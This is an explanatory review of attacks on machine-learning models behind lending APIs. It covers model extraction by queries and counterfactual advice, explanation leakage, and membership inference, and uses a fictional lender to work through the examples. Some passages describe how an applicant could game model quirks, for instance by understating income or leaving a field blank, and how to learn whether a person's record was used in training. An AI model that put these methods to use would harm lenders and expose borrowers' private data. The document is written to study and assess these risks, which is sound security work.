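Careful query selection helped less as the models became more complex. On logistic models with several possible outcomes, line-search retraining did no better than uniform sampling, possibly because it divided its searches among several boundaries. On neural networks, neither refinement helped much at the numbers of queries the researchers tried, and fidelity of about 99% took 108,200 queries.

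| Target model | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two outcomes | 41 queries, 100% fidelity | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several outcomes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 internal units | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.2% on realistic inputs |

These are averages over the datasets that Tramèr and colleagues tested. They doubted that customers would benefit from copying a neural network this way to get free predictions, since few need 100,000 of them. A competitor would have more reason to copy one, since 108,200 queries would have cost about 11 dollars at the price Amazon charged in 2016.

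### Odd corners of the model, and how a good copy misses them

Someone who wants a bad application approved can look for places where the model behaves strangely. In the example tree, an applicant with a debt of 3 who started work six months ago scores 58% with an income of 30, and the lender approves. With an income of 40, the same applicant scores 44%, and the lender refuses. Real trees can develop such quirks because training divides the records into ever smaller groups, and a small group may happen to contain unusually good or bad payers. An applicant who knew about this quirk could get approved by understating their income, which a lender checking for exaggerated incomes might not notice.

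To find places where more income lowers the score, the prober has to raise the income in small steps, because bisection can miss them, just as it can miss a narrow band of refusals. The prober sees every drop if the API returns scores, but only drops that cross the cut-off if it returns just yes or no. Tree path-finding is more thorough because a full list of leaves and their limits shows every such drop.

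Blank fields can also produce strange answers, and services handle them differently. If the fictional lender's original formula treated a blank debt as zero, the applicant with an income of 36, a debt of 10 and three years in the job could raise their score from 47.5% to 71% by leaving the debt field empty. BigML's trees stopped at the missing field, which creates a different loophole. With such a tree, a new employee with an income of 40 who left the years blank would get the result for everyone with an income above 35, most of whom have probably been in their jobs for more than a year. Neither loophole would be much use if the real application form required an answer.

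Very small leaves are the hardest to find. If one applicant in 500 falls into a leaf with an unusual decision, a surrogate that misses only that leaf still agrees with the lender on 99.8% of applicants. A prober who submits randomly chosen realistic applicants needs about 1,500 queries for a 95% chance of hitting the leaf at least once, and a single hit does not reveal where its edges are. Adaptive retraining may not help, because it concentrates on forms near the copy's boundary. If the small leaf lies far from that boundary, the copy will give wrong answers there with high confidence, and the method will send few queries to correct them.

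Two surrogates with similar fidelity can give the same person different answers. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, copied neural networks that predicted income, employment and house moves from US census data. They made thousands of versions of each copy by randomly switching off a small share of its internal units. On the income data, fidelity mostly stayed above 85% with one extraction method and above 91% with the other. Yet when they switched off at most 3% of the units, between 20% and 74% of people received a different answer from at least one version.

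That range is less alarming than it sounds, because one differing version out of 5,000 is enough to count. The version furthest from the original copy, a more informative measure, disagreed with it about 8% to 10% of people. All the versions came from altering a single copy, so the experiment does not measure how much independent extractions would differ. It does show that average fidelity leaves many individual decisions uncertain. Measures of fairness between Black and white people also varied among the versions for income and employment. A journalist who tested a copy for discrimination might therefore find a disparity that the lender's own model does not have, or miss one that it does have.

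A fraudster can tolerate more errors than a journalist, because a single query to the real simulator is enough to check a promising loophole. Tramèr and colleagues cite work on deep neural networks in which copies with a fidelity of only about 80% were good enough to design inputs that fooled the original. A rough copy can therefore help find a model's weaknesses even if it is a poor substitute for the model. But it will not reveal loopholes in regions it has copied wrongly, and some of the model's strangest decisions may be there.

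### What earlier studies over- and understated

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that extraction studies drastically overestimate what queries contribute, because much of the reported success comes from data the attacker already has. A bank with its own loan records could train a model that agrees with a competitor's on most applicants without sending any queries. If that model reached 88% fidelity, queries that raised it to 90% would have added only two percentage points.

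The paper's examples include the neural network that Tramèr and colleagues copied with about a thousand queries. The criticism is less convincing here because the attack used random inputs instead of real records, and each answer contained five precise probabilities, far more information than a label. The criticism applies better to experiments that start with records from the same source as the target's training data.

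Some attacks need much less data. Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021), in *First to Possess His Statistics*, generated their queries from published averages and variances and reported copies as good as those from earlier attacks that started with real records. An attacker could similarly use official statistics on income and household debt to generate applicants for a loan form. But those statistics may not show how the fields vary together, so many of the generated applicants may have improbable combinations of values.

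Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, studied which conditions matter most when an attacker trains a surrogate on labels alone. They tried 180 combinations of surrogate design, data, query budget and query strategy against each of three models that sort small photographs into ten categories. They concluded that the difficulty of the task and the quality of the attacker's data matter more than the size and design of the target model, which earlier studies had overemphasized. Using artificial images, no real photographs and at most 45,000 queries, they matched earlier attacks that had used about a hundred times as many queries.

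They consider the target's accuracy the most neglected factor. Surrogates reproduced the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so a more accurate target was easier to copy. If the same holds for loans, lenders have some accidental protection, because even a good lending model is often wrong. Repayment depends on events such as illness and divorce that no lender can predict from an application form. But the three targets in the study were all between 92% and 97% accurate, and none used tabular data. Poor accuracy also wouldn't protect a logistic model that displays its scores, because an attacker who solves the equations recovers the exact weights, including those responsible for the model's mistakes.

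### Boosted trees and other models for tabular data

Many modern models for tabular data combine large numbers of trees. A random forest averages trees that it trains separately, while a boosted model, such as one made with XGBoost, adds up small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. The trees' overlapping splits cut the input space into far more boxes than a single tree would, and the prober sees only the combined score. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that such models would be harder to copy but did not test any.

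*TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) generates artificial applicants that cover as many pairs of field values as possible, such as low income with high debt, and concentrates on cases where the current copy disagrees with the target. The target returned probabilities, and the copy was always a small neural network with 32 internal units. The following table shows the copy's fidelity on the Adult data and on a public credit-card default dataset of 30,000 customers.

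| Target model | Adult | Credit-card default |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| XGBoost | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Random forest | 84.4% | 87.7% |
| TabTransformer, a neural network designed for tables | 86.1% | 87.1% |

The method achieved the highest fidelity in 14 of 16 comparisons with five older attacks. The researchers allowed each older attack 9,600 queries, while their own method trains for 630 steps on batches of 128 artificial applicants. If every batch were new, that would be about 80,000 queries, so the comparison may favour their method.

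The credit-card figures also make the copies look better than they are. About 78% of the customers in that dataset did not default, so a model that always predicted repayment would have an accuracy of about 78%. When Pereira and colleagues ran the 2016 attack on the neural network, the copy had a fidelity of 90.9% and an accuracy of 77.8%. They also measured how often each copy ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repaid, where 50% is no better than chance. This copy scored 52%, and their own copy of the random forest scored 49% despite its fidelity of 87.7%, so a competitor could not use either one to tell good customers from bad ones. The copies apparently agreed with the targets so often mainly because copies and targets alike predicted repayment for nearly everyone.

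The results suggest that combinations of trees are harder to copy than a simple neural network, but part of the difference may come from the surrogate. A small neural network's score changes smoothly, so it is poorly suited to imitating the thousands of small boxes into which the trees divide the inputs. An attacker who trained an XGBoost surrogate on the same answers might do better. Magara and colleagues matched the type of surrogate to the type of target when they copied five types of tabular model with 100 to 1,000 queries and no explanations, but those five included random forests and not boosted trees.

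### From public datasets to a real lender

All these experiments used public data, and most of it only loosely resembles a lender's. German Credit has 1,000 records, and the Adult dataset contains no loans. The credit-card dataset describes people who already had a card, whereas a loan simulator deals mainly with new applicants. A large lender may train its model on millions of accounts. That alone would not make a logistic model harder to copy, but a tree trained on more records can grow many more leaves, and the number of queries needed to copy it grows with the number of leaves.

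The researchers usually also knew what kind of model they were copying. Tramèr and colleagues found the type and range of every field in the German Credit model in BigML's public gallery. To test the effect of a wrong guess, they copied one logistic model as if it were a large neural network. Fidelity fell from 100% to 99.5%, even with ten times as many queries. The drop was small, but a large neural network is flexible enough to imitate a logistic model closely. They did not test the opposite mistake, in which a prober assumes a simple formula and the lender uses boosted trees. A prober could detect the mistake by comparing the surrogate's answers with new ones from the simulator, and then fit another type of model to the answers already collected.

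The targets also stayed the same throughout each attack. A real lender may raise its cut-off, change its prices or retrain its model while someone is probing it. The answers would then come from two models, and equations that mix them could give weights that match neither model. The attacks on logistic models take minutes and would probably finish before any change. But someone who spreads 100,000 queries over several months would have to repeat some old queries regularly to check that the answers have not changed.

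The most important difference is that the prober in the experiments could set every field, which is not possible with tools that look people up in a credit file. If the fictional lender took the debt figure from such a file, someone whose recorded debt was 10 could still work out that the required income was 50 − 4 × years, but not that each extra unit of debt raises it by two.

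## Experiments that use explanations and advice on how to be approved

A counterfactual explanation shows a refused applicant what would have changed the decision, and a prober can use the same information. Under its original formula, the fictional lender refuses the applicant with an income of 36, a debt of 10 and three years in the job. From the refusal alone, a prober learns only that the required income is above 36. If the lender also advises that 38 would have been enough, the prober learns the threshold itself, which would otherwise take about ten more queries to find by bisection.

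An API that always returns the nearest approved application reveals more. Otto and colleagues point out that every application closer to the refused one than this counterfactual must also be refused, so one answer reveals the decision for a whole region of possible applications.

An attacker can work out a linear model's formula from exact counterfactuals, but many models have curved or stepped boundaries. Most experiments therefore use counterfactuals as extra training examples for a surrogate model.

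The success of such an attack does not prove that the explanations caused it. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on model extraction. They argue that the right test is to compare the same attacker, with the same background knowledge and number of queries, with and without the explanations:

added leakage = success with answers and explanations − success with answers alone

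Many studies change the query strategy or the surrogate at the same time, so their results do not isolate what the explanations contributed.

### Training a copy on advice

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) ran the first experiments of this kind in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. For each record they submitted, they collected the target's decision and one counterfactual, which gave them two labelled examples, one on each side of the boundary. They then trained a neural network on these examples. Their targets were neural networks trained on the Adult and credit-card default data, and on COMPAS, a set of Florida offenders' records used to predict reoffending.

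With 1,000 queries taken from the same source as the training data, the copies reached a fidelity of about 94% on Adult, 93% on COMPAS and 98% on the credit-card data. On Adult, an attacker who knew only how common each value of each field was, and not how the fields vary together, still reached about 93%. One who knew only the permitted values and filled in forms at random reached 84% to 86%. Knowing the design of the target network made little difference. Fidelity rose when the API returned several different counterfactuals for each query.

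For comparison, the researchers also trained copies on decisions alone. On Adult, the copy reached only 81% with 8,059 queries. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of the advice, because the decision-only copies had apparently learned to give nearly everyone the same answer. The Adult copy's accuracy was 76.06%, almost exactly the share of people in the data who earn $50,000 or less. The credit-card copy's accuracy was 77.86%, almost exactly the share of customers who did not default.

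This can happen when one decision is much more common than the other in the training examples. Counterfactuals prevent it because each one has the opposite decision from its query, which balances the examples. An attacker without advice could also correct the imbalance, for instance by giving the rarer decision more weight, so the comparison probably exaggerates what the advice added. The imbalance also makes the result of 84% to 86% for random forms less impressive, since giving everyone the same answer would score only a few points lower.

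The best copies performed well. On the credit-card data, the copy with 98% fidelity was also nearly as accurate as the target, so it had learned to distinguish between customers. It is unclear how many more queries a competent attacker would have needed without advice.

### When the copied boundary is in the wrong place

Counterfactuals can also bias a surrogate. Training tends to place the boundary midway between the approved and the refused examples. Suppose a prober enters an income of 20, with a debt of 10 and three years in the job, and learns that 38 would have been enough. A surrogate trained on these two points would put the threshold at about 29. It would approve people with incomes between 29 and 38, all of whom the lender refuses. More queries reduce the error only if some of the refused applications lie close to the boundary.

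Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, call this problem decision boundary shift. To remedy it, they submit the counterfactual as a new query and ask for its counterfactual. For an income of 38, the API would return an income just below 38, which the lender refuses. The two incomes lie very close to the threshold, one on each side, so their midpoint is almost exactly right. They train the surrogate only on such pairs and leave out the original query.

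This method works only if the API tells approved applicants how they could be refused. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such advice is uncommon, though they suggest it could warn people what to avoid. Aïvodji and colleagues also relied on such advice in their experiments, because they collected a counterfactual for every query, whatever the decision.

A lender is more likely to advise only the people it refuses. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) studies this case and corrects the shift by changing how the surrogate learns. Ordinary training treats a counterfactual as a typical approval and pushes its score towards 100%, which moves the threshold away from it and towards the refused applications. Their method treats the counterfactual as a borderline case and stops pushing once its score reaches 50%. Training still pushes the scores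 of refused applications towards zero, so in the example the threshold moves up from 29 towards 38. A counterfactual well inside the approved region does no harm, because the method does not penalise scores above 50%.

They tested the correction on small neural networks with 400 queries. They used the three datasets already mentioned and HELOC, a set of applications for home-equity credit lines that the US credit-scoring company FICO published.

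| Dataset | Realistic inputs, ordinary training | Realistic inputs, corrected | Uniform inputs, ordinary training | Uniform inputs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit-card default | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

The credit-card result matters most for lending. In the earlier experiment on the same data, a copy that gave everyone the same answer could apparently reach a fidelity of 88.5%. A copy at 89% may therefore be nearly useless, whereas one at 99% must reproduce most of the target's refusals. The correction also made the attack more dependable, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 8.9 percentage points to 0.9. Both versions of the attack had the same advice, so the table shows the value of better training, not of the advice itself.

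Dissanayake and Dutta also calculated how quickly a copy improves if the API returns exact nearest counterfactuals. Each counterfactual gives the prober a flat surface that touches the boundary at that point, and together these surfaces approximate a curved boundary. If the approved region is smooth and has no dents, the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of counterfactuals and d the number of inputs. At this rate, halving the error takes twice as many counterfactuals with three inputs, but about 700 times as many with 20. The guarantee assumes uniformly distributed inputs, and the error fell faster in their tests, but the calculation shows that the single-query result for linear models depends heavily on the boundary being flat.

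### Exact copies of trees and forests

Decision trees have stepped boundaries, and the method Tramèr and colleagues used to copy them fails when the API hides the scores. Khouna and colleagues showed that counterfactuals can replace the scores. The small tree from the previous section first tests whether income is above 35. It then tests whether debt is above 5 for people on lower incomes, and whether tenure is above one year for people on higher incomes. In this example, the form accepts incomes up to 100, debts up to 20 and tenures up to ten years, and the API measures each change as a share of the field's range.

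1. The prober submits the middle of the form, with an income of 50, a debt of 10 and five years in the job. The lender approves, and the nearest refusal is at an income of 35. The prober divides the form there.
2. In the lower part, the prober submits an income of 17.5 with the same debt and tenure. The lender refuses, and the nearest approval within that part has a debt of 5. The prober divides the lower part there.
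3. In the upper part, the prober submits an income of 67.5. The lender approves, and the nearest refusal within that part has one year in the job. The prober divides the upper part there.
4. The prober submits the middle of each of the four resulting parts and learns that none of them contains a counterfactual. Everyone within a part therefore gets the same decision, and the copy is complete after seven queries.

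The weak point is the phrase "within that part", because step 2 
requires the API to search for advice that leaves the income at 35 or below. An ordinary tool would advise the applicant to raise their income above 35, since that is a smaller change than halving the debt, but the prober already knows that threshold. Magara and colleagues say that explanation services in use rarely allow such a restricted search. A tool that let applicants state the highest income they could realistically reach would come closer to allowing one.

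Given such an API, the method also copies random forests exactly. On COMPAS, a forest of 100 trees with nearly 7,000 nodes took about 130 queries to copy. The number of queries grew far more slowly than the number of nodes. Large forests contain many redundant tests, so a much smaller tree can often reproduce all their decisions.

But Khouna and colleagues tested forests only on COMPAS, and that model had only five inputs, three of them yes-or-no questions. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of thresholds in each field. A model with ten thresholds in each of 20 fields could divide the possible inputs into 11²⁰ boxes, too many to explore. The researchers also tested single trees on datasets with more inputs, including German Credit. Their method usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the 2016 method, although the advantage was smaller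 for large trees on the datasets with the most inputs.

If a lender gave less exact advice to protect its model, it would stop the exact method but could help an attacker who trains a surrogate. When Khouna and colleagues ran the earlier training-based attacks, approximate counterfactuals usually produced better copies than optimal ones, probably because approximate counterfactuals are more varied, whereas optimal ones all lie right next to the boundary.

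### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes as each input changes. For a linear model, returning it is almost the same as publishing the weights. If the fictional lender returned the gradient of z, every applicant would see 0.05 for income, −0.10 for debt and 0.20 for tenure. The gradient of the probability would be smaller, about 0.0125, −0.025 and 0.05 for the applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and three years in the job. These values have the same ratios as the weights, so one query would reveal all the ratios.

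In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved that gradients can also reveal a simple neural network, and that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to h × log h, where h is the number of internal units, regardless of the number of input features. With ordinary label queries, the number must grow at least in proportion to h times the number of input features.

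Oksuz and colleagues report one of the experiments from that study, on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries. The number of queries understates how much information the attacker received, because each gradient contains a number for each of the image's 784 pixels, so 10 gradients contain 7,840 numbers.

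Loan applicants are unlikely to see a raw gradient. Gradients are mainly used to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a result, and Aïvodji and colleagues note that they are hard to interpret for tabular data. They would also be useless for a decision tree, whose score is constant within each box and jumps at the edges.

### Importance scores and the edges of bins

Lenders are more likely to say which details counted most, which methods such as LIME and SHAP show with importance scores. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) used these scores to guide an attack. The attacker starts with a few records, asks for explanations and changes the most important inputs one at a time. Each changed record becomes a new query, and the surrogate model trains on all the answers.

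LIME also shows where to make the changes, because it reports the range, or bin, that contains the applicant's value. If it reported that an income between 31 and 44 counted against an applicant, the attacker would next try incomes just below 31 and just above 44.

*AUTOLYCUS* tested the whole procedure on six datasets and several simple types of model. Oksuz and colleagues say the procedure produced a very similar copy of a logistic model that diagnoses breast cancer with only 100 queries. The data have 30 inputs, though, so 31 queries would be enough to recover such a model exactly if the service displayed its probabilities.

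Magara and colleagues tested which parts of the attack mattered. They used six datasets, Adult and five others on breast cancer, crops, handwritten digits, mushrooms and applications to nursery schools. They also used five types of model: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For each of the 30 combinations, they trained ten versions of the target on different samples of the data. The attacker had 1,000 queries, or 100 for the small breast-cancer dataset.

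They first replaced the importance ranking with a random choice of inputs and left everything else unchanged. If the ranking had been helping, fidelity should have fallen. With SHAP, the ranked version was on average 0.16 percentage points worse than the random one, with a 95% interval from 1.77 points worse to 1.35 better. With LIME, it was 0.64 points worse, again with an interval that included zero. The ranking helped in some combinations and hurt in others. On the mushroom data, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees but lowered it by 11.2 for logistic regression.

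This result concerns only the order of importance, and an attacker can use the numbers themselves in other ways. Suppose the fictional lender displayed exact SHAP values for z, calculated as if the inputs were independent. For a linear model, each value is then the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's input and the average. Raising the income from 36 to 46 would increase its SHAP value by 0.5, so the weight is 0.05. An attacker who changed every field between two queries would learn every weight from those two queries, even with 20 inputs. A list of reasons in words would not allow this calculation.

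The second test used LIME's bin edges as the starting points for new queries. This raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by up to 41 points for logistic regression on the crop data. The large gains came from datasets of continuous measurements. On Adult, the only dataset of the six about people's finances, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 2.6.

By default, LIME places the bin edges at the quartiles of its background data, so they would be the same for any model explained with that data. The edges may disclose something about a lender's customers, such as their median income, but even the large gains do not mean that they reveal how the lender makes decisions.

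Magara and colleagues therefore let the attacker calculate quartiles from its own data. In the 12 combinations where the service's edges had clearly helped, the attacker's edges worked just as well, and on average 0.7 points better. On the crop data, one record per crop type was enough to reproduce the gain for logistic regression.

In other tests, the service's edges still helped more than the attacker's own. On the handwritten digits, they raised fidelity for logistic regression by 18.6 points, compared with 12.9 for edges that the attacker calculated from one record per digit. The attacker's edges also helped less when its data left out some of the possible answers. With records for 11 of the 17 crops, or 7 of the 10 digits, the service's edges raised fidelity by about one point more on average than the attacker's. With 6 crops or 4 digits, the difference was about five points. A prober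 who knew only wealthy applicants might misjudge the quartiles of a lender's customers in a similar way, although official income statistics would help correct this.

The researchers then built a stronger attack, also called CUTPURSE, which requests no explanations. It calculates its own quartiles, generates varied artificial records, and bisects between records with different answers to find points near the boundary. The table shows its average fidelity and that of simpler versions of the attack.

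| What the attacker uses | All 30 combinations | Adult, five models |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 68.8% | 79.5% |
| Answers and importance ranking | 69.6% | 80.0% |
| Answers, importance ranking and the service's bin edges | 76.3% | 80.4% |
| Answers and the attacker's own bin edges | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Answers, own bin edges, varied records and bisection | 80.1% | 84.3% |

Withholding the bin edges would weaken the attack in the third row but not the two below it. The strongest attack did worse than *AUTOLYCUS* on the two datasets with only categorical features, where quartiles mean little, and it sometimes did worse with only 100 queries. Its copy of the logistic model for breast cancer reached only 78%, but the service returned probabilities, so solving equations could have recovered that model exactly.

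All the figures for Adult are modest. In the experiment by Aïvodji and colleagues, a copy that apparently gave nearly everyone the same answer reached 81% on it. Magara and colleagues make no claim about neural networks or other kinds of explanation and did not test counterfactuals.

### How much easier explanations make extraction

The table also shows that the test Oksuz and colleagues propose can overstate how much explanations leak. When the same attacker works first without explanations and then with them, fidelity rises from 68.8% to 76.3%, but an attacker who calculates a few quartiles gets the same 7.5-point gain without explanations. For a fair comparison, the attacker without explanations should be free to use the best substitute available.

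An attacker can work out LIME's default bin edges without querying the lender. Attackers can also replace counterfactuals with bisection, but bisection takes about ten queries for each point on the boundary. Counterfactuals therefore do provide information about the model, and their main effect is to reduce the number of queries that extraction takes.

The number of queries that advice saves depends on what else the API returns. If the lender displays precise scores, advice can save very few, because a logistic model is already easy to copy. If the lender displays only decisions, ideal advice reduces the queries needed for a model with 20 inputs from about 200 to between one and 21. Advice helps most when the lender uses a decision tree and hides its scores. The copies made from decisions alone, described in the previous section, matched as few as 54% of answers, whereas restricted counterfactuals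 give an exact copy.

Experiments that change only the explanation are still rare. Oksuz and colleagues single out an image-recognition study that compared similar attacks with and without explanations. The largest gains in accuracy were between 1.25 and 9.25 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that the amount of information a query reveals can vary, because the service may run its model many times to produce one explanation. A lender that counts only submitted forms could miss how much each reply reveals.

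None of these experiments used a lender's own advice tool. Real advice may be rounded to the nearest thousand euros, avoid changes that an applicant cannot make, or cover only one field. Some tools offer a real customer's record as the example to follow, which exposes that customer as well as the model. The distance from an applicant's record to the nearest approval can also give some indication of whether that record was in the training data.

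A lender that must legally explain refusals can still choose some of what it discloses. On this evidence, naming the main reasons in words does little to help a prober. Stating the exact income that would have been enough spares the prober from searching for it, and exact importance scores for a linear model can reveal every weight in two queries.

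## Experiments that test whether one person's record was used in training

In membership inference, an attacker who already has one person's record tries to find out whether the lender trained its model on it. This differs from copying the model, which a competitor can do without learning anything about the lender's customers.

A positive result reveals more about some people than others, depending on whose records the lender collected. An ordinary scorecard draws on good payers, defaulters and refused applicants, so membership may show only that the person once applied to this lender. It reveals more if everyone in the training data shares a damaging fact, such as a default. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical parallel. If researchers train a model only on cancer patients, to predict how they respond to a drug, anyone who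 can show that a person's record was used learns that the person had cancer.

A model that shows that high debt predicts default reveals something about everyone with high debt, including people who never dealt with the lender. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) argue that the creator of a useful model cannot prevent this, so they study only the extra risk to people whose own records are in the training data.

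### How training leaves traces of individual records

Membership inference works because many models give different answers for their training records than for new ones. The usual cause is overfitting, in which the model fits accidents in the training data as well as general patterns.

Suppose the fictional lender lets its decision tree grow until one leaf contains a single past borrower, who defaulted and had an income of 31, a debt of 4 and 27 years in the job. The simulator would show 0% for exactly these details but 58% for an income of 30 or 32. If the lender had left this borrower out of the training data, all three queries would return about 58%. Anyone who knew the borrower's details could therefore find out with a few queries that the borrower had taken a loan and defaulted.

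Such accidents are much less likely with the lender's original formula, because training sets only three weights and a constant. If the lender estimated these four numbers from 10,000 loans, a typical person's record would change their own probability by at most about 0.04 percentage points. A simulator that displays one decimal place would usually hide the change.

An attacker will rarely see a difference as obvious as a 0% surrounded by 58%s, so they have to learn how answers for members tend to differ from those for non-members. Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models for this purpose. The method would work against a lender as follows.

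1. The attacker collects records similar to the lender's and trains several models on them, leaving some records out of each. These are the shadow models.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with the records it was trained on and with others, and labels every answer "in" or "out".
3. The attacker trains a further model to tell the "in" answers from the "out" answers.
4. The attacker queries the lender with the target person's record and gives the answer to this last model, which predicts whether the person is a member.

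Shokri and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. Half of the test records had been used in training, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time. The table shows some results for Google. In the shopping data, each record lists which of 600 products a person bought, and the model sorts people by shopping style.

| Data | Model's accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Share of flagged records that were members |
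|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, two answers | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shopping, two styles | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping, ten styles | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Shopping, 100 styles | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Texas hospital stays, 100 procedures | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

A loan decision model most resembles the models in the first two rows, where the attack failed. Those models barely overfitted, and they also revealed less per query. With two possible answers, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so the attacker learns only one number per query, whereas the model with 100 styles returned 100.

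Overfitting does not explain all of the differences, and the type of model evidently matters too. One of the Amazon models for 100 styles was 50 percentage points more accurate on training records than on new ones, compared with 34 points for Google's. Yet the attack was more precise against Google's model, with a median precision across the styles of 94%, compared with 84% for the Amazon model.

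The attacker does not always need real records to train the shadow models. In the test with 100 styles, precision was still 79.5% when the researchers generated artificial shoppers from the overall popularity of each product. Precision was 89.6% when they instead searched for artificial records that the target model classified with confidence, but this version found only about half of the members. The search took 156 queries per record, or about 4.7 million for all 30,000 records, which would be hard to hide from a lender.

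### When the lender shows only a decision

The simplest label-only attack flags a record as a member if the model's answer for it is correct. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the gap attack, because its success depends on the gap between the model's accuracy on training records and on new ones:

accuracy of the attack = 1/2 + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records) / 2

For the Adult model in the table, this gives 50.3%, the same as the precision of the much more elaborate shadow-model attack. To use the gap attack against a lender, the attacker must know whether the person repaid, and someone who never borrowed has no repayment history to check.

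A better label-only attack measures how much the attacker can alter a record before the decision flips. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so a record far from the boundary is more likely to have been used in training. For a logistic model, this distance gives the same information as the hidden score. Two applicants to the fictional lender each have a debt of 10 and three years in the job. The one with an income of 40 can lose 2,000 euros of income before the lender refuses, and the one with an income of 50 can lose 12,000. The model's probabilities, 52.5% and 64.6%, rank the two applicants in the same order.

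For tabular data, Choquette-Choo and colleagues estimated this distance by submitting 10,000 randomly altered copies of each record and counting how often the model's answer stayed correct. They attacked neural networks trained on 1,600 records of where people in Bangkok had been, or on 10,000 records from the other datasets. Half of the test records were again members of the training set. The table shows how often each attack was right.

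| Data | Gap attack | Attack with scores | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping, 100 styles | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Hiding the scores therefore did little to protect the first three models. But on Adult, the dataset closest to lending, 10,000 queries per person did no better than the gap attack. Even 58.7% probably overstates the risk from a well-built model. The formula implies that this network was about 17 percentage points more accurate on its training records than on new ones, while the gap for Google's Adult model was less than one point.

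The other experiments in the paper used photographs, which suit the attack because every pixel can change slightly. One network had been trained on 30,000 examples to sort photographs into 100 categories. By searching for the smallest change that would flip the network's answer, the researchers identified membership correctly 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack with scores and 83.5% for the gap attack. On a task with ten categories, about 2,500 queries per photograph were enough to match the attack with scores.

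Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, independently developed a similar attack and tested it only on images. For their most overfitted network with ten categories, the average change needed to flip the answer was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. More queries helped up to about 2,500 per image, but 131 were enough to rank a random member above a random non-member 82% of the time. They also chose the cut-off distance without real data, by measuring the distances for 100 random images that could not have been in the training set.

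Their second attack starts with model extraction. The attacker labels a set of similar images with the target's answers, trains a surrogate on them and then uses the surrogate's scores to test for membership. On the same overfitted network, the attack ranked members above non-members 94% of the time. The surrogate was never trained on the target's training images, so the labels alone had carried some information about membership. It is unknown whether this works for a small surrogate of a loan model, and an average ranking does not show whether the attacker could be sure about any one person.

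### What an average success rate hides

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use two imaginary attacks to show that attacks with the same average accuracy can pose very different risks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses for everyone else, so it exposes some people completely. The second is right 50.05% of the time for each person, which makes it useless.

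A real attack can fail in the same way. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack that flags records the model predicts unusually well. On a network that sorts photographs into ten categories, the attack was right 60% of the time, but of the 1% of photographs it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. Its apparent success came from recognising non-members, since a photograph that the model predicts very badly was almost certainly not in its training data.

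They therefore recommend fixing the false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged) at a very low value, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly flagged). Testing many people shows why false alarms matter. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 candidates using an attack with a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | 5,000 are members | 100 are members |
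|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 50 | 1 |
| Non-members flagged | 5 | about 10 |
| Share of those flagged who are members | 91% | 9% |

The attack is equally good in both columns, which differ only in the base rate, the share of candidates who are members. The first column describes a broker who sent half of a client list to one lender. The second describes someone testing names from a stolen marketing list against a small lender, and most of the flags there would be false. For a flag to be more likely right than wrong, at least one candidate in 11 must be a member. The attack also misses 99% of members in both columns, so a person it does not flag may still be one.

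The early label-only attacks look much weaker by this standard. Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, points out that these attacks give every misclassified record a distance of zero and so treat it as a non-member, as the gap attack does. After removing the misclassified images from the test, Xu found that distance alone identified between 0% and 0.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These figures are rough, because each test had about 500 non-members, so a single false alarm exceeds 0.1%. But they suggest that much of the earlier success came from the gap attack.

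### Why unusual records are more exposed

An attacker who uses a single cut-off for everyone also ignores how much people differ. An applicant with a very high income lies far from the decision boundary whether or not the lender trained on their record. The lone defaulter in the overgrown tree lies very close to it, because a 1,000-euro change in income flips the decision. An attacker looking for large distances would miss this borrower, even though the tree reveals more about them than about anyone else.

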